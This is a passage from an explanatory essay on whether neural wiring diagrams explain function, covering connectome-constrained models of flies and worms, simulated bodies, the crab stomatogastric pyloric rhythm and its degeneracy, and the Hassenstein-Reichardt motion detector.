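The opposite solutions for T4c raise the question of when wiring and a task determine a single solution. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied this mathematically in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They used an artificial "teacher" network to represent the brain and trained a "student" network with the same wiring, but different neuron and synapse properties, to reproduce the teacher's activity. Because they could inspect the teacher, they had ground truth.

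They found that a connectome is often not enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a particular task. For example, suppose two neurons receive the same signal, s, and multiply it by unknown factors g₁ and g₂. A third neuron adds the results, and the task requires a total of 2s. The wiring and the task establish only that g₁ + g₂ = 2, so both neurons might contribute equally, or one might produce the whole total while the other stays silent.

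Recording one of the two neurons resolves the ambiguity for both. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar likewise found that recording a small subset of a network's neurons can remove the ambiguity, so that the student's activity matches the teacher's even in unrecorded neurons. The number of neurons needed depends on how many ways the unknown activity can vary. If the activity of all the neurons is a mixture of D known patterns in unknown amounts, each recorded neuron provides one equation, and D well-chosen neurons can be enough even in a network of thousands. Recording a neuron that takes part in none of the patterns doesn't help. Beiran added in a 2024 van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar that the theory can rank neurons by how much recording them would help.

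Activity is also easier to predict from wiring when the wiring is sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to predict their activity from their wiring and task. When 10 percent of the possible connections existed, the median correlation between the predicted and actual responses was 0.85. With 80 percent, it fell to 0.38, because many more arrangements of weights could perform the task. If the modeller also had rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density. These results are encouraging for modelling nervous systems, which are sparsely wired, but the test networks lacked the feedback loops that are common in brains.

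A model that fits recordings well may still fail to predict what happens when an experimenter intervenes. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) modeled mouse cortex by adding biological constraints to a standard artificial network, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons and communication by spikes. Some of these constraints improved the network's predictions of what happens when light changes the neurons' activity, both in simulated data and in mice. Biological knowledge much coarser than a full connectome can therefore be useful.

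Another way to separate causes from correlations is to intervene while collecting the data. Stimulating neurons at random times keeps researchers from mistaking a hidden neuron's influence on two others for a connection between them, because the hidden neuron's activity has no systematic relation to the stimulation. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes estimating the causal effects between the fly's neurons this way, using the connectome to narrow the search. Its analysis of the wiring suggests that the brain's activity divides among small, largely independent groups of neurons, but only stimulation experiments can show whether it does.

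### Who supplies the function

A model with 3,250 fitted weights can predict how a worm's neurons will respond without showing what any neuron is for. Similarly, the simulation of the 32-bit adder predicts every voltage without showing that the circuit adds. The worm model is also less complete than the adder simulation, because its weights are estimates and its neurons follow a simplified rule.

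In the fly studies, researchers supplied much of the functional description at the start. Lappalainen and colleagues chose motion detection because decades of research had shown that the pathways they modeled perform it. Shiu and colleagues knew which neurons taste sugar and which one lifts the proboscis, so they could interpret the neurons in between as a feeding circuit. Without those labels, the same simulation would have shown only that activating some cells makes others fire.

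The models are more useful for working out how a circuit performs a known task. Lappalainen and colleagues examined the currents in their simulated T4 cells and found that excitation arrives quickly and inhibition arrives later from a neighbouring position, which agrees with experiments. This short description of the mechanism would also apply to other networks with different weights. The model made the mechanism easier to find, but a person had to decide which currents to compare and recognise that their timing explained why the cells respond most strongly to one direction of motion.

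Someone who knows what to look for can also propose a function for cells that nobody has studied. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the fly's connectome to work out which parts of the visual field provide input to several cell types. He concluded that these cells probably detect a stimulus's orientation and contribute to shape perception. The idea of an orientation detector came from earlier vision research, and his conclusion still has to be tested with recordings.

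Some neuroscientists want to reverse engineer an entire nervous system, with *C. elegans* as the obvious candidate. In their 2023 proposal, they write that linking neural activity to interpretable function is arguably the ultimate goal of their field. They also expect the attempt to show which measurements matter and which can be skipped in larger brains. A complete simulation would let researchers try far more interventions than they could on living worms, but they would still need a hypothesis about what a group of neurons computes to choose among them.

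## Simulated animals and the gap between right behaviour and right mechanism

Researchers usually choose the inputs to a fitted model of a nervous system, but a living animal partly creates its own, because every movement changes what it sees, smells and feels. To include this feedback, researchers connect a simulated nervous system to a simulated body. Many different mechanisms can produce the same walk, so watching the simulated animal walk is in one way a weaker test than a table of correlations, even though it looks more convincing.

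### Joining a nervous system to a body

The simulation runs in a loop. A physics program calculates how the body moves, and the body's sensors set the activity of sensory neurons. Activity spreads through the connectome to the motor neurons, which set the forces at the joints, and the body moves again.

The connectome covers only the middle of this loop. It doesn't specify how strongly a bent leg excites a sensory neuron, or how much force a motor neuron produces. Modellers can write rules for these steps by hand or use reinforcement learning, which adjusts an artificial network by trial and error to raise a score, such as how closely the simulated legs follow those of filmed animals.

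OpenWorm, a volunteer project to recreate *C. elegans* in a computer, is an early example. *The OpenWorm Project* (Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues, 2015) describes the project's first long-term goal as reproducing the worm's behaviour in a variety of environments, closely enough to satisfy a statistical comparison with real worms. By 2018, according to the project overview *OpenWorm*, the team had combined a body model that moves through fluid or gel with software for building models of the nervous system. The project offers a framework for many possible worm models rather than a single finished one.

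Fly simulations long lacked a complete path from the senses to the legs. Shiu and colleagues' brain model includes the motor neurons for feeding, but the leg motor neurons are in the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) mapped both parts in one female. It found that the sensory cells with the most influence on a motor neuron are mainly in the same body part, so a simulation that connects the wrong sensors to the wrong neurons loses much of this organisation. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male's brain and nerve cord, made with the Janelia Research Campus.

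Janelia had also worked with Google DeepMind on a detailed model of the fly's body. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes how an artificial network, trained to mimic real flies, makes this body walk and fly, using its simulated eyes to steer in flight. The network was not copied from a fly's wiring, so realistic walking does not require a connectome.

Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, claimed earlier in 2026 that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, and released a video of the brain controlling a virtual body. Eon says it fed the output of Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model into a simulation of the fly's brain, and attached this to a body with 87 joints. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the company also used reinforcement learning to join the pieces. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia,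 said that any random network connected to the body in this way might make it walk, and that Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to tell whether its model was better. Philip Shiu, who led the earlier brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that it was not a full copy of a fly and suggested "digital twin" instead. Even that may be too generous, since the review *Connectomes* calls such a simulation a twin of the wiring, run under assumed dynamics in a single state.

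### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington team released *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), which connected the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* to Janelia's simulated fly body. The team based each connection's strength on its number of synapses and its sign on the sending neuron's transmitter, then kept both fixed.

The body has 148 sensors for the angles of its legs and trunk and how they change, and 42 actuators that move its six legs. Brunton and colleagues fed random mixtures of the sensor readings to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, ignoring whether a neuron normally responds to touch, chemicals or posture. At the other end, they trained an artificial network, the decoder, to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. In simplified form, the system is

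x(t+1) = f(A x(t) + R s(t))

forces(t) = D(m(t))

Here x is the activity of the worm's neurons, s is the sensor readings and m is the activity of the motor neurons. The worm's wiring A and the random mixing table R stay fixed. Only the decoder D is trained, with a reward for reproducing the joint movements of real walking flies.

The sphinx walked realistically, with joint angles and leg coordination close to those of the flies it imitated. But worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has in its whole nervous system.

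A little trigonometry helps explain how this can work. Suppose two of the worm's motor neurons rise and fall at the stepping rate, one following sin(ωt) and the other cos(ωt), where ω sets the rate. The decoder can produce the same rhythm with any delay or advance φ by adding them in the right proportions:

sin(ωt + φ) = cos(φ) × sin(ωt) + sin(φ) × cos(ωt)

If one leg steps half a cycle after another, its weights are −1 and 0. If it steps a quarter of a cycle before the other, they are 0 and 1. Real joint movements are more complicated than sine waves, but the decoder is more powerful than a weighted sum and has many more signals to use. The worm's neurons don't have to create the rhythm. Brunton and colleagues attribute the neurons' cyclic activity to the sensors, whose signals cycle because the legs are stepping.

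Brunton and colleagues conclude that the exercise "teaches us nothing about either animal". The worm's wiring serves only as a source of varied signals, and they argue that a randomly connected network would work just as well. Reservoir computing already uses fixed random networks this way, training only the output stage. They say that training the worm's synapses as well would have made the problem worse.

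*The digital sphinx* did not test a random network, which is the main gap in its case. In the reviews eLife published with the paper in August 2026, one reviewer asked for tests that replaced the connectome with a random network, shuffled its connections or used a simpler dynamical system. The same reviewer noted that imitating a short stretch of walking may be an easy computational task, in which case success reveals little about any model, however biological. The editors called the work "valuable" and the evidence for its basic claim "solid", but wanted more analysis and a better description of the methods.

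The other two reviewers doubted that the sphinx was entirely meaningless. Worms crawl in rhythmic waves, and flies are thought to walk with the help of circuits that generate rhythms, so the decoder might have found a real rhythm generator in the worm's wiring and adapted it to legs. One of these reviewers suspected that the same wiring would be harder to adapt to a task like visual navigation.

This is possible, but the walking alone is not evidence for it. Brunton and colleagues could test it by cutting off the sensors to see whether the rhythm continues, and by shuffling the wiring to see whether the walking gets worse. Even a positive result would show only what worm circuits can be used for, not how flies walk. The reviewer's harder question was how anyone would have recognised a meaningless model if it had contained a fly's brain and plausible sensory connections.

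### Flies that play video games

That question became practical within days of the male connectome's release. Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) describes simulated flies that dance to "YMCA", solve a Rubik's Cube and, after hundreds of failed attempts, parallel park. Many of their makers were hobbyists using AI coding tools, and some were openly looking for the silliest thing a fly could do.

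In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), Patrick Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, examines the demonstrations whose code he could find. He reports that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that plays Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, was overtrained on one track, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, as in the sphinx, or adjusted the connectome's own weights until the output was right. Mineault writes that in either case "the connectome is beside the point".

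*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the layout of the fly's brain for a controller that learns to move a simulated body. Adjusting the weights during training keeps that layout but discards the information in the fly's synapse counts. If the layout helped a network learn, that would be an interesting engineering result, but the trained weights could still produce walking by a mechanism that no fly uses.

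One of the Doom demonstrations comes closer to the way a fly learns. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* explains that each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and the program converts neural activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program activates two dopamine neurons. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* adds that activating them changes almost 4,200 connections in the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain involved in learning about odours. The demonstration's maker, Alex Wormuth, told Business Standard that the fly had killed an enemy, but that he didn't think it had learned that it needed to.

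*Fly Rig Anatomy* (boat.horse, 2026) describes a small walking robot with a more complete loop. Its webcam drives the simulated visual system, the leg motor neurons control its motors, and its motion sensors feed back into the neurons for balance and leg position. But the software calculates the direction of motion in the image and sends the result to T4 and T5, the fly's direction-sensitive cells, so it has already done the computation one would want the wiring to explain. On the output side, the left and right leg neurons only set motor speeds, and a mechanical linkage turns the rotation into steps.

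### Controls on an untrained fly

One way to avoid having a trained decoder produce the behaviour by itself is to train nothing. In the October preprint *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated the female connectome's 172,433 neurons with the parameters of Shiu and colleagues' model. Fixed, hand-written rules connected this network to a virtual body. Twenty simulated flies searched nine walled arenas containing 32 odour sources in total.

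| Simulated fly | Average number of sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 |
| Scrambled wiring | 5.80 |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 |

The scrambled network kept the number and signs of each neuron's connections but changed its partners. The sphinx lacked this control, and the large difference shows that the measured wiring contributed something. A second control shows that feedback mattered too. When Minnick and colleagues disconnected a fly's senses and replayed a successful fly's leg commands from a slightly rotated starting position, the disconnected fly reached 2 percent of the sources, compared with 94 percent for a fly that could sense its surroundings.

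What the wiring contributed is less impressive than the table suggests. The hand-written rule for steering is roughly

turn towards the left = valence × (odour on the left − odour on the right)

The valence is the balance between mushroom-body output neurons that promote approach and those that promote avoidance. The wiring supplies this number, while the rule compares the two sides and chooses the direction. The valence was 1.41 with the measured wiring and 0.11 with scrambled wiring, which left the mushroom body almost silent. In an arena with three sources, setting the valence to 1.44 by hand raised the average number of sources the scrambled fly reached from 0.10 to 2.55. With the same setting, a fly without a mushroom body went from reaching none of the sources to reaching all three.

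The output of these neurons also barely varied, at 153.7 to 154.9 spikes per time step in all 180 runs with the measured wiring, so a constant would have worked nearly as well. A scrambled network can therefore fail just because its output is at the wrong level. A fairer control would also match the measured network's overall level of activity. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that the connectome computes the turn.

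The learning experiment is an even clearer case of right behaviour with the wrong mechanism. Minnick and colleagues paired an odour with a simulated punishment that weakened synapses in the mushroom body. Before training, all 20 flies reached the source of the odour, and afterwards none did, as they would if they had learned that the odour was dangerous. But none reached it after punishment without the odour either, so the flies had not learned to associate the two.

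This happened because about two thirds of the simulated Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's main neurons, kept firing without an odour, so punishment alone weakened their synapses. In real flies, only 5 to 10 percent of these cells respond to an odour. Minnick and colleagues reduced the output of one class of neurons to 15 percent of its original strength, which brought the response to test odours into a realistic range and left most Kenyon cells quiet when there was no odour. Punishment alone then had no effect on the simulated flies' approach, while pairing it with the odour still stopped all 20 from reaching the source.

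Comparing the model with recordings revealed an error that was not apparent from its behaviour. But the researchers used the measured range to choose the correction, so the model's agreement with that range is no longer an independent test. A stricter test would require the model to predict activity withheld from the fitting, as some of the models without bodies did. The sphinx could never pass such a test as a model of a fly, because a fly has no corresponding neurons to record from.

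Minnick and colleagues also switched off the steering rules and activated individual neurons that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. This is a harder test than navigation, because experimenters have activated many of the same neurons in living flies. Activating DNa01 on one side turned the simulated fly towards that side, as it does in real flies, and the scrambled network did not reproduce this pattern. Activating DNa02 on either side alone had no clear effect, although DNa02 also steers real flies. The giant fibre, which triggers a real fly's escape jump, had no effect when activated. The connectome omits the electrical junctions between the giant fibre and the jump muscle's motor neuron. When Minnick and colleagues added a strong connection there by hand, the motor neuron responded.

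The successes and failures depended partly on background activity. In an otherwise silent network, both steering neurons turned the fly the wrong way, because they could only add activity to the legs on their own side. With input from the odour receptors, the left and right DNa01 neurons each turned it the right way. Minnick and colleagues predict that in living flies both types of steering neuron work by reducing ongoing activity on one side, and that they will therefore have no effect when there is no activity to reduce.

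## A small motor circuit worked out cell by cell

A simulated fly's behaviour is hard to judge partly because nobody knows in enough detail how a living fly's neurons produce behaviour. Neuroscientists have come much closer to a full account of the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that moves the stomach of crabs, lobsters and related animals. *Overview of the Stomatogastric Nervous System* (2000) reports that it has around 30 neurons, mostly motor neurons, which control around 40 pairs of muscles.

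The ganglion produces two main rhythms. The gastric mill rhythm moves the teeth inside the stomach, and one cycle takes 6 to 10 seconds in the crab *Cancer borealis*. The pyloric rhythm has a cycle of about a second and drives the muscles of the pylorus, which filters the chewed food. Researchers can remove the ganglion together with its nerves and neighbouring ganglia and keep it alive in a dish, where it produces much the same rhythms as in the animal, so they can alter the circuit and see at once whether it still works.

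### One cycle of the pyloric rhythm

Four types of neuron produce the core of the pyloric rhythm. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) reports an average cycle of 1.51 seconds across 99 lobsters.

| Neurons | Cells | Average burst, in seconds from the start of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior burster (AB) and pyloric dilator (PD) | 1 and 2 | 0 to 0.58 |
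| Lateral pyloric (LP) | 1 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| Pyloric (PY) | 5 to 8 | 1.14 to 1.67 |

The cycle starts with AB, the pacemaker. Its ion channels make its voltage rise and fall rhythmically without rhythmic input, and it fires a burst of spikes at each peak. Gap junctions carry the rise to the two PD neurons, so all three fire together.

AB and PD silence LP and PY by inhibiting them. All the chemical synapses in this circuit are inhibitory, so none of them excites LP or PY. These two cell types fire by rebound. When the inhibition ends, their voltage overshoots its resting level and sets off a burst. A current called I<sub>h</sub>, which switches on when a neuron's voltage is low and raises the voltage again, contributes to this rebound.

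LP recovers first, for two reasons. Its own membrane rebounds faster, and the inhibition it receives ends sooner. AB releases glutamate, which acts briefly and mainly affects LP. PD releases acetylcholine, which acts for longer and mainly affects PY. In Prinz and colleagues' model, the fraction of inhibition that remains t milliseconds after the pacemaker's burst is roughly

e^(−t/40) for glutamate and e^(−t/100) for acetylcholine

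After 100 milliseconds, only 8 percent of the glutamate inhibition is left, compared with 37 percent of the acetylcholine inhibition.

LP and PY also inhibit each other. LP's synapse onto PY is weak, so LP can suppress PY only briefly, while PY's synapse onto LP is strong and helps to end LP's burst. Then AB reaches its next peak, and the pacemaker group silences both LP and PY. LP also inhibits PD, but constant use normally weakens this synapse so much that AB's own properties set the speed of the rhythm.

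A wiring diagram would not show that AB can oscillate alone or that LP rebounds faster than PY. It also would not show that the gastric mill rhythm, produced by neurons in the same ganglion, has no such pacemaker and arises from the interaction of its cells.

### Recording, killing and blocking

The ganglion's neurons have large cell bodies, and researchers can recognise the same ones in every animal and keep electrodes in several of them for hours. If each spike in one neuron comes just before a dip in another's voltage, the first probably inhibits the second.

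Such paired recordings are ambiguous when gap junctions link some of the cells. In the spiny lobster, each LP spike precedes a dip in voltage in both PD and AB, and bursts in AB and PD precede a large dip in LP. Nine wiring diagrams fit these observations. To choose among them, researchers killed single neurons by filling them with a dye and shining bright light on them, then recorded from the rest. These recordings, together with experiments that changed the cells' voltages, showed that LP inhibits PD directly but has no synapse onto AB. The dip spreads from PD to AB through the gap junctions.

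The same technique separated the pacemaker group's effects on its targets. Killing the PD cells left LP and PY with only AB's inhibition, and killing AB left them with only PD's. Drugs could also separate the synapses. *Pharmacological dissection of pyloric network of the lobster stomatogastric ganglion using picrotoxin* (Bidaut, 1980) relied on picrotoxin, a poison that blocks the circuit's glutamate synapses but largely spares those that use acetylcholine.

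*Roles for electrical coupling in neural circuits* reports that cell killing revealed differences between AB and PD, which researchers had thought quite similar, in their ability to produce bursts, their transmitters, the hormones they respond to, and their inputs and outputs. A method that grouped neurons by correlated activity, such as the factorisation that Jonas and Kording tried on the microprocessor, would probably have put the two neurons together.

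One of these differences explains why proctolin, a peptide that speeds up slow pyloric rhythms, never drives them beyond one cycle per second. *A small-systems approach to motor pattern generation* (Nusbaum and Beenhakker, 2002) describes how Hooper and Marder worked this out. Proctolin drove an isolated AB neuron at two to three cycles per second but had no effect on isolated PD neurons. By killing the PD neurons one after the other in an otherwise intact circuit, Hooper and Marder found that these cells had been slowing AB through the gap junctions.

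These experiments establish the steps separately, but together the steps might still not produce the rhythm. *Pattern generation in the lobster (Panulirus) stomatogastric ganglion. II. Pyloric network simulation* (1979) tested this with a computer model whose parameters came mostly from measurements of cells and synapses and were not adjusted to match the rhythm. On its first run, the model produced bursts in the right order, with the observed gap between PD and LP. The first simulation of the worm's signals did much worse, probably because few such measurements were available for the worm.

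### One wiring diagram, many rhythms

In the 1960s and early 1970s, according to Nusbaum and Beenhakker, neuroscientists believed they could explain a behaviour once they had identified all of a circuit's neurons and connections. Work on this ganglion and similar circuits changed their minds. Other neurons release more than 15 neuromodulators into the ganglion, and applying different ones to the same ganglion produces different pyloric rhythms.

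Dopamine, for example, strengthens AB's activity and inhibits PD. AB's brief inhibition then dominates PD's longer inhibition, and this helps shift the timing of the other neurons. Dopamine also changes a potassium current in those neurons, with the same result.

Researchers understand some of these changes well enough to reproduce them. Two peptides, proctolin and CCAP, switch on the same current, but proctolin does so in two pyloric neurons that don't respond to CCAP. Swensen and Marder used a dynamic clamp, a device that measures a neuron's voltage many times a second and injects the current that an extra set of channels would pass. By adding the missing current to those two neurons, they turned the CCAP rhythm into the proctolin rhythm. This is close to the test of understanding that Gurushankar and Grover proposed, which is to produce a desired behaviour with as few changes as possible.

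Modulators can also change which circuit a neuron belongs to. Some neurons fire with the pyloric rhythm, the gastric mill rhythm or both, depending on conditions. When active, one neuron, the pyloric suppressor, can break up the pyloric, gastric mill and oesophageal circuits, combine some of their neurons into a new circuit with its own rhythm, and silence the remaining neurons.

The LPG neurons normally fire with the pyloric rhythm. A more recent paper, *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, reports that a peptide lets them also produce slower bursts in time with the gastric mill. The pyloric rhythm speeds up during these bursts, and killing the LPG neurons eliminated the speedup. The labels "pyloric circuit" and "gastric mill circuit" are therefore accurate only for a particular chemical state.

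### Twenty million model circuits

The same wiring can produce different rhythms, and different circuits can also produce the same rhythm. Prinz and colleagues asked how precisely a circuit's properties must be set for it to work. They simplified the pyloric circuit to three model neurons, one for AB and PD together, one for LP and one for PY, joined by seven synapses. They had five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all with realistic behaviour in isolation. Each synapse could have one of five strengths, from zero to a value that almost fixes the receiving neuron's voltage, and the three synapses onto PY had a sixth option. The number of combinations is

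(5 × 5 × 6) × (5⁴ × 6³) = 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000

Prinz and colleagues spent several months simulating all of them, then applied two tests. The looser test required bursts in the right order, with a gap after the pacemaker's burst. The stricter one also required 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, to fall within two standard deviations of their averages for the 99 lobsters.

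| Model circuits | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features realistic | 452,516 | 2.2% |

Each of the 150 combinations of neurons produced a realistic rhythm with at least one set of synapses. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was weak in 99.9 percent of the realistic circuits, as it is in real animals. Two circuits with nearly identical rhythms differed at least threefold in every property that Prinz and colleagues compared.

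This is degeneracy, in which different parts or parameter values produce the same behaviour, and philosophers discuss it under multiple realizability. The values still matter, since almost 98 percent of the combinations failed. A synapse can be strong or weak as long as the rest of the circuit compensates.

Degeneracy makes it hard to work backwards from activity to mechanism. Knowing that a circuit produces a realistic rhythm rules out about 44 of every 45 candidates but leaves 452,516. Even a more exact record of the rhythm doesn't single out one circuit. When Prinz and colleagues chose three rhythms and searched for circuits that matched them to within 10 percent on all 15 features, they still found between 207 and 633 circuits for each.

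Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can show that animals are built with such different parameters. The objection is fair, because a circuit that works in simulation may not exist in any animal. A real circuit must also respond properly to neuromodulators, and this requirement might rule out many of the candidates. Later simulations tested this by adding the effects of dopamine or of a drug that blocks potassium channels, and the circuits that passed still differed widely in their parameters.

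Measurements also support degeneracy, though over a smaller range. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) measured three potassium conductances (how easily current flows through each type of channel) in the same identified neuron from 22 crabs. The highest value of each was 2.9 to 4.0 times the lowest, although this type of neuron has a stereotyped firing pattern. In *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) found experimentally that synaptic interactions can compensate for differences in neurons' excitability.

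### Why an average animal may not work

Modellers often measure each property in several animals and build their models from the averages. Golowasch and colleagues showed how this can fail. They built 2,000 model neurons, each with five randomly chosen conductances, and found 164 that fired exactly one spike per burst. A model neuron with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst.

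| Model neuron | Sodium conductance | Potassium conductance | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 2 | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 3 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

To fire a second spike, a neuron needs enough potassium current to reset its voltage after the first and enough sodium current to produce the second. A neuron with too little of either fires only once, so on a plot of the two conductances, the one-spike neurons form an L with one arm along each axis. The average of points from both arms falls between the arms, where neurons have enough of both currents to fire again.

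Allowing for some variation around the average did not solve the problem. Golowasch and colleagues tried 500 more neurons within one standard deviation of the average and accounted for the correlations between conductances, but only 28 percent fired one spike. Plotting each conductance separately did not reveal the problem either, because neither plot showed two distinct groups. The team recommends measuring several properties together in the same animal.

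Averaging sometimes works. For neurons that fired two or more spikes per burst, the averaged models fired the right number of spikes. But a modeller who has only averages cannot tell whether averaging has worked. The same problem could affect models of *C. elegans* or the fly that combine measurements from many animals, since average connection strengths may describe a nervous system that no animal has.

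### Heat, acid and hidden differences

Circuits that behave alike under normal conditions may respond differently to stress. Crabs and lobsters cannot regulate their body temperature, so the pyloric circuit has to keep working as the water warms and cools. In *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response*, Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) warmed the crab's ganglion from 11 to 21 °C. The rhythm became about 1.75 times as fast, but each neuron kept its place in the cycle. A burst that began halfway through the cycle still did, which requires all the delays to shrink in proportion.

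When they blocked I<sub>h</sub> with caesium, warming increased the rhythm's speed by a factor of only about 1.35, and LP's burst came earlier in the cycle as the temperature rose. The size of the effect differed substantially between crabs, revealing differences that had been hidden in the normal rhythm. The published version of *Ih block reveals separation of timescales in pyloric rhythm response* suggests that degeneracy is the likely reason, because some combinations of currents depend on I<sub>h</sub> more than others.

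A circuit's rhythm can also look normal when the circuit is close to failing. In *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024) heated ganglia in normal, acidic and alkaline solutions until their rhythms broke down. The rhythms differed little across the solutions until shortly before they broke down, which happened at lower temperatures in very acidic or alkaline solutions.

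*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives a general reason why perturbations are informative. A circuit has many more parameters than its output has independent features, and therefore many sets of parameters must give the same output. Recording the circuit under several conditions adds constraints that can rule out some of these sets. Simulations can suggest which conditions to try. For instance, the 2025 modelling study *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* suggests that altering the neurons' own channels would disturb the rhythm more than altering their synapses.

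### What made the explanation possible

Researchers could explain the pyloric rhythm because they knew what they had to explain. Most of the neurons connect to muscles, so their bursts have a visible purpose, and a recording shows whether the rhythm is intact. Some stomach muscles respond so slowly that they stay contracted between bursts, so their movement doesn't always match the firing. Even so, researchers didn't have to guess what the activity stood for, as the investigator of the adder had to with its voltages.

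Researchers could find the same cell in each animal, so one laboratory could kill a neuron that another had recorded from and build on its results. By 2002, about 15 laboratories had worked on the system for some 30 years. The circuit was also small, which made interventions easier to interpret, because removing one of ten or so neurons often has an immediate and dramatic effect, while removing one of several thousand may have none.

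The experimenters also chose most interventions to decide between specific explanations. They killed the PD neurons to find out whether LP inhibits AB directly, and added a current to two neurons to test whether it accounted for the difference between two rhythms. Jonas and Kording had no such explanations to test when they damaged the microprocessor's transistors. Researchers built their explanation of the ganglion from the bottom up, starting with cells and synapses, but they knew from the start that the circuit's function was to produce a rhythm.

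## Sensory and navigation circuits whose computation was found

Researchers studying the pyloric rhythm could see what the circuit was for because its neurons move muscles. The function of a neuron several synapses behind the eye or ear can't be seen this way. Researchers studying sensory circuits often had a theory of what the neurons would have to compute, based on behaviour or the logic of the task. Some of these theories were decades old before researchers found the cells that perform the computation.

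### Motion detection in the fly

A photoreceptor responds to brightness, so a passing bar affects it the same way whichever direction the bar moves. To detect direction, a circuit has to compare signals from at least two points in space, delaying one relative to the other and combining them nonlinearly. *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion* (Borst, Haag and Mauss, 2019) describes how Hassenstein and Reichardt arrived at a specific design for such a circuit in 1956 without examining any neurons. They let beetles walk on a spherical maze of Y-shaped junctions and analysed which way the beetles turned in response to moving patterns.

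Their detector delays the signal from one point and multiplies it by the current signal from the neighbouring point. A mirror-image unit does the same with the points swapped, and the detector subtracts the second product from the first. With L and R for the brightness at the left and right points, and a delay of one time step,

output(t) = L(t−1) × R(t) − R(t−1) × L(t)

| Stimulus | L at steps 1 and 2 | R at steps 1 and 2 | Output at step 2 |
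|---|---|---|---|
| Spot moving right | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1 |
| Spot moving left | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1 |
| Flash at both points | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 × 0 − 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Steady light | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0 |

The steady light shows why the subtraction matters. The first product alone would be 1, although nothing is moving.

Instead of a fixed delay, the full model uses a low-pass filter, which smooths a signal and makes it lag. For a pattern of moving stripes, the average output is then proportional to

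sin(2πd/λ) × 2πfτ / (1 + (2πfτ)²)

Here d is the distance between the two points, λ is the width of one light and one dark stripe together, f is the number of such pairs that pass per second, and τ is the filter's time constant. The output peaks at f = 1/(2πτ) for stripes of any width, so the speed that produces the strongest response doubles when the stripes are twice as wide. An engineer would be unlikely to design a speedometer this way, so finding the same dependence on stripe width in an animal is good evidence for the model. In the 1970s, researchers found large neurons in the fly, called tangential cells, whose voltage rises for motion in one direction and falls for motion in the other. Borst and colleagues report that these cells' responses depend on stripe frequency and contrast as the model predicts.

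Tangential cells respond to large parts of the visual field, so they must collect the results of many local detectors. The behaviour of cells so far downstream could not settle how the local detectors work. Barlow and Levick had proposed a rival design for the rabbit's retina, in which a delayed signal vetoes a neighbouring signal when an object moves opposite to the preferred direction (the "null" direction). *The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway* points out more generally that the early models were under-constrained, because nobody had measurements from the neurons that compute direction.

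Anatomists had already catalogued nearly all the candidate cells. One visual region, the medulla, has more than 60 cell types in each of its repeated columns, but the cells were too small to record from, so researchers could only guess at their functions. For decades they had a successful theory but could not match the cell types to it.

Genetic tools eventually let researchers image or block one cell type at a time. They found that T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones. Each type has four subtypes, one for each main direction. Blocking both types abolished the tangential cells' response to motion and the fly's tendency to turn with a moving scene. The cells that provide input to T4 and T5 have no preferred direction, so the direction of motion must be computed in T4 and T5.

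### Two inputs or three

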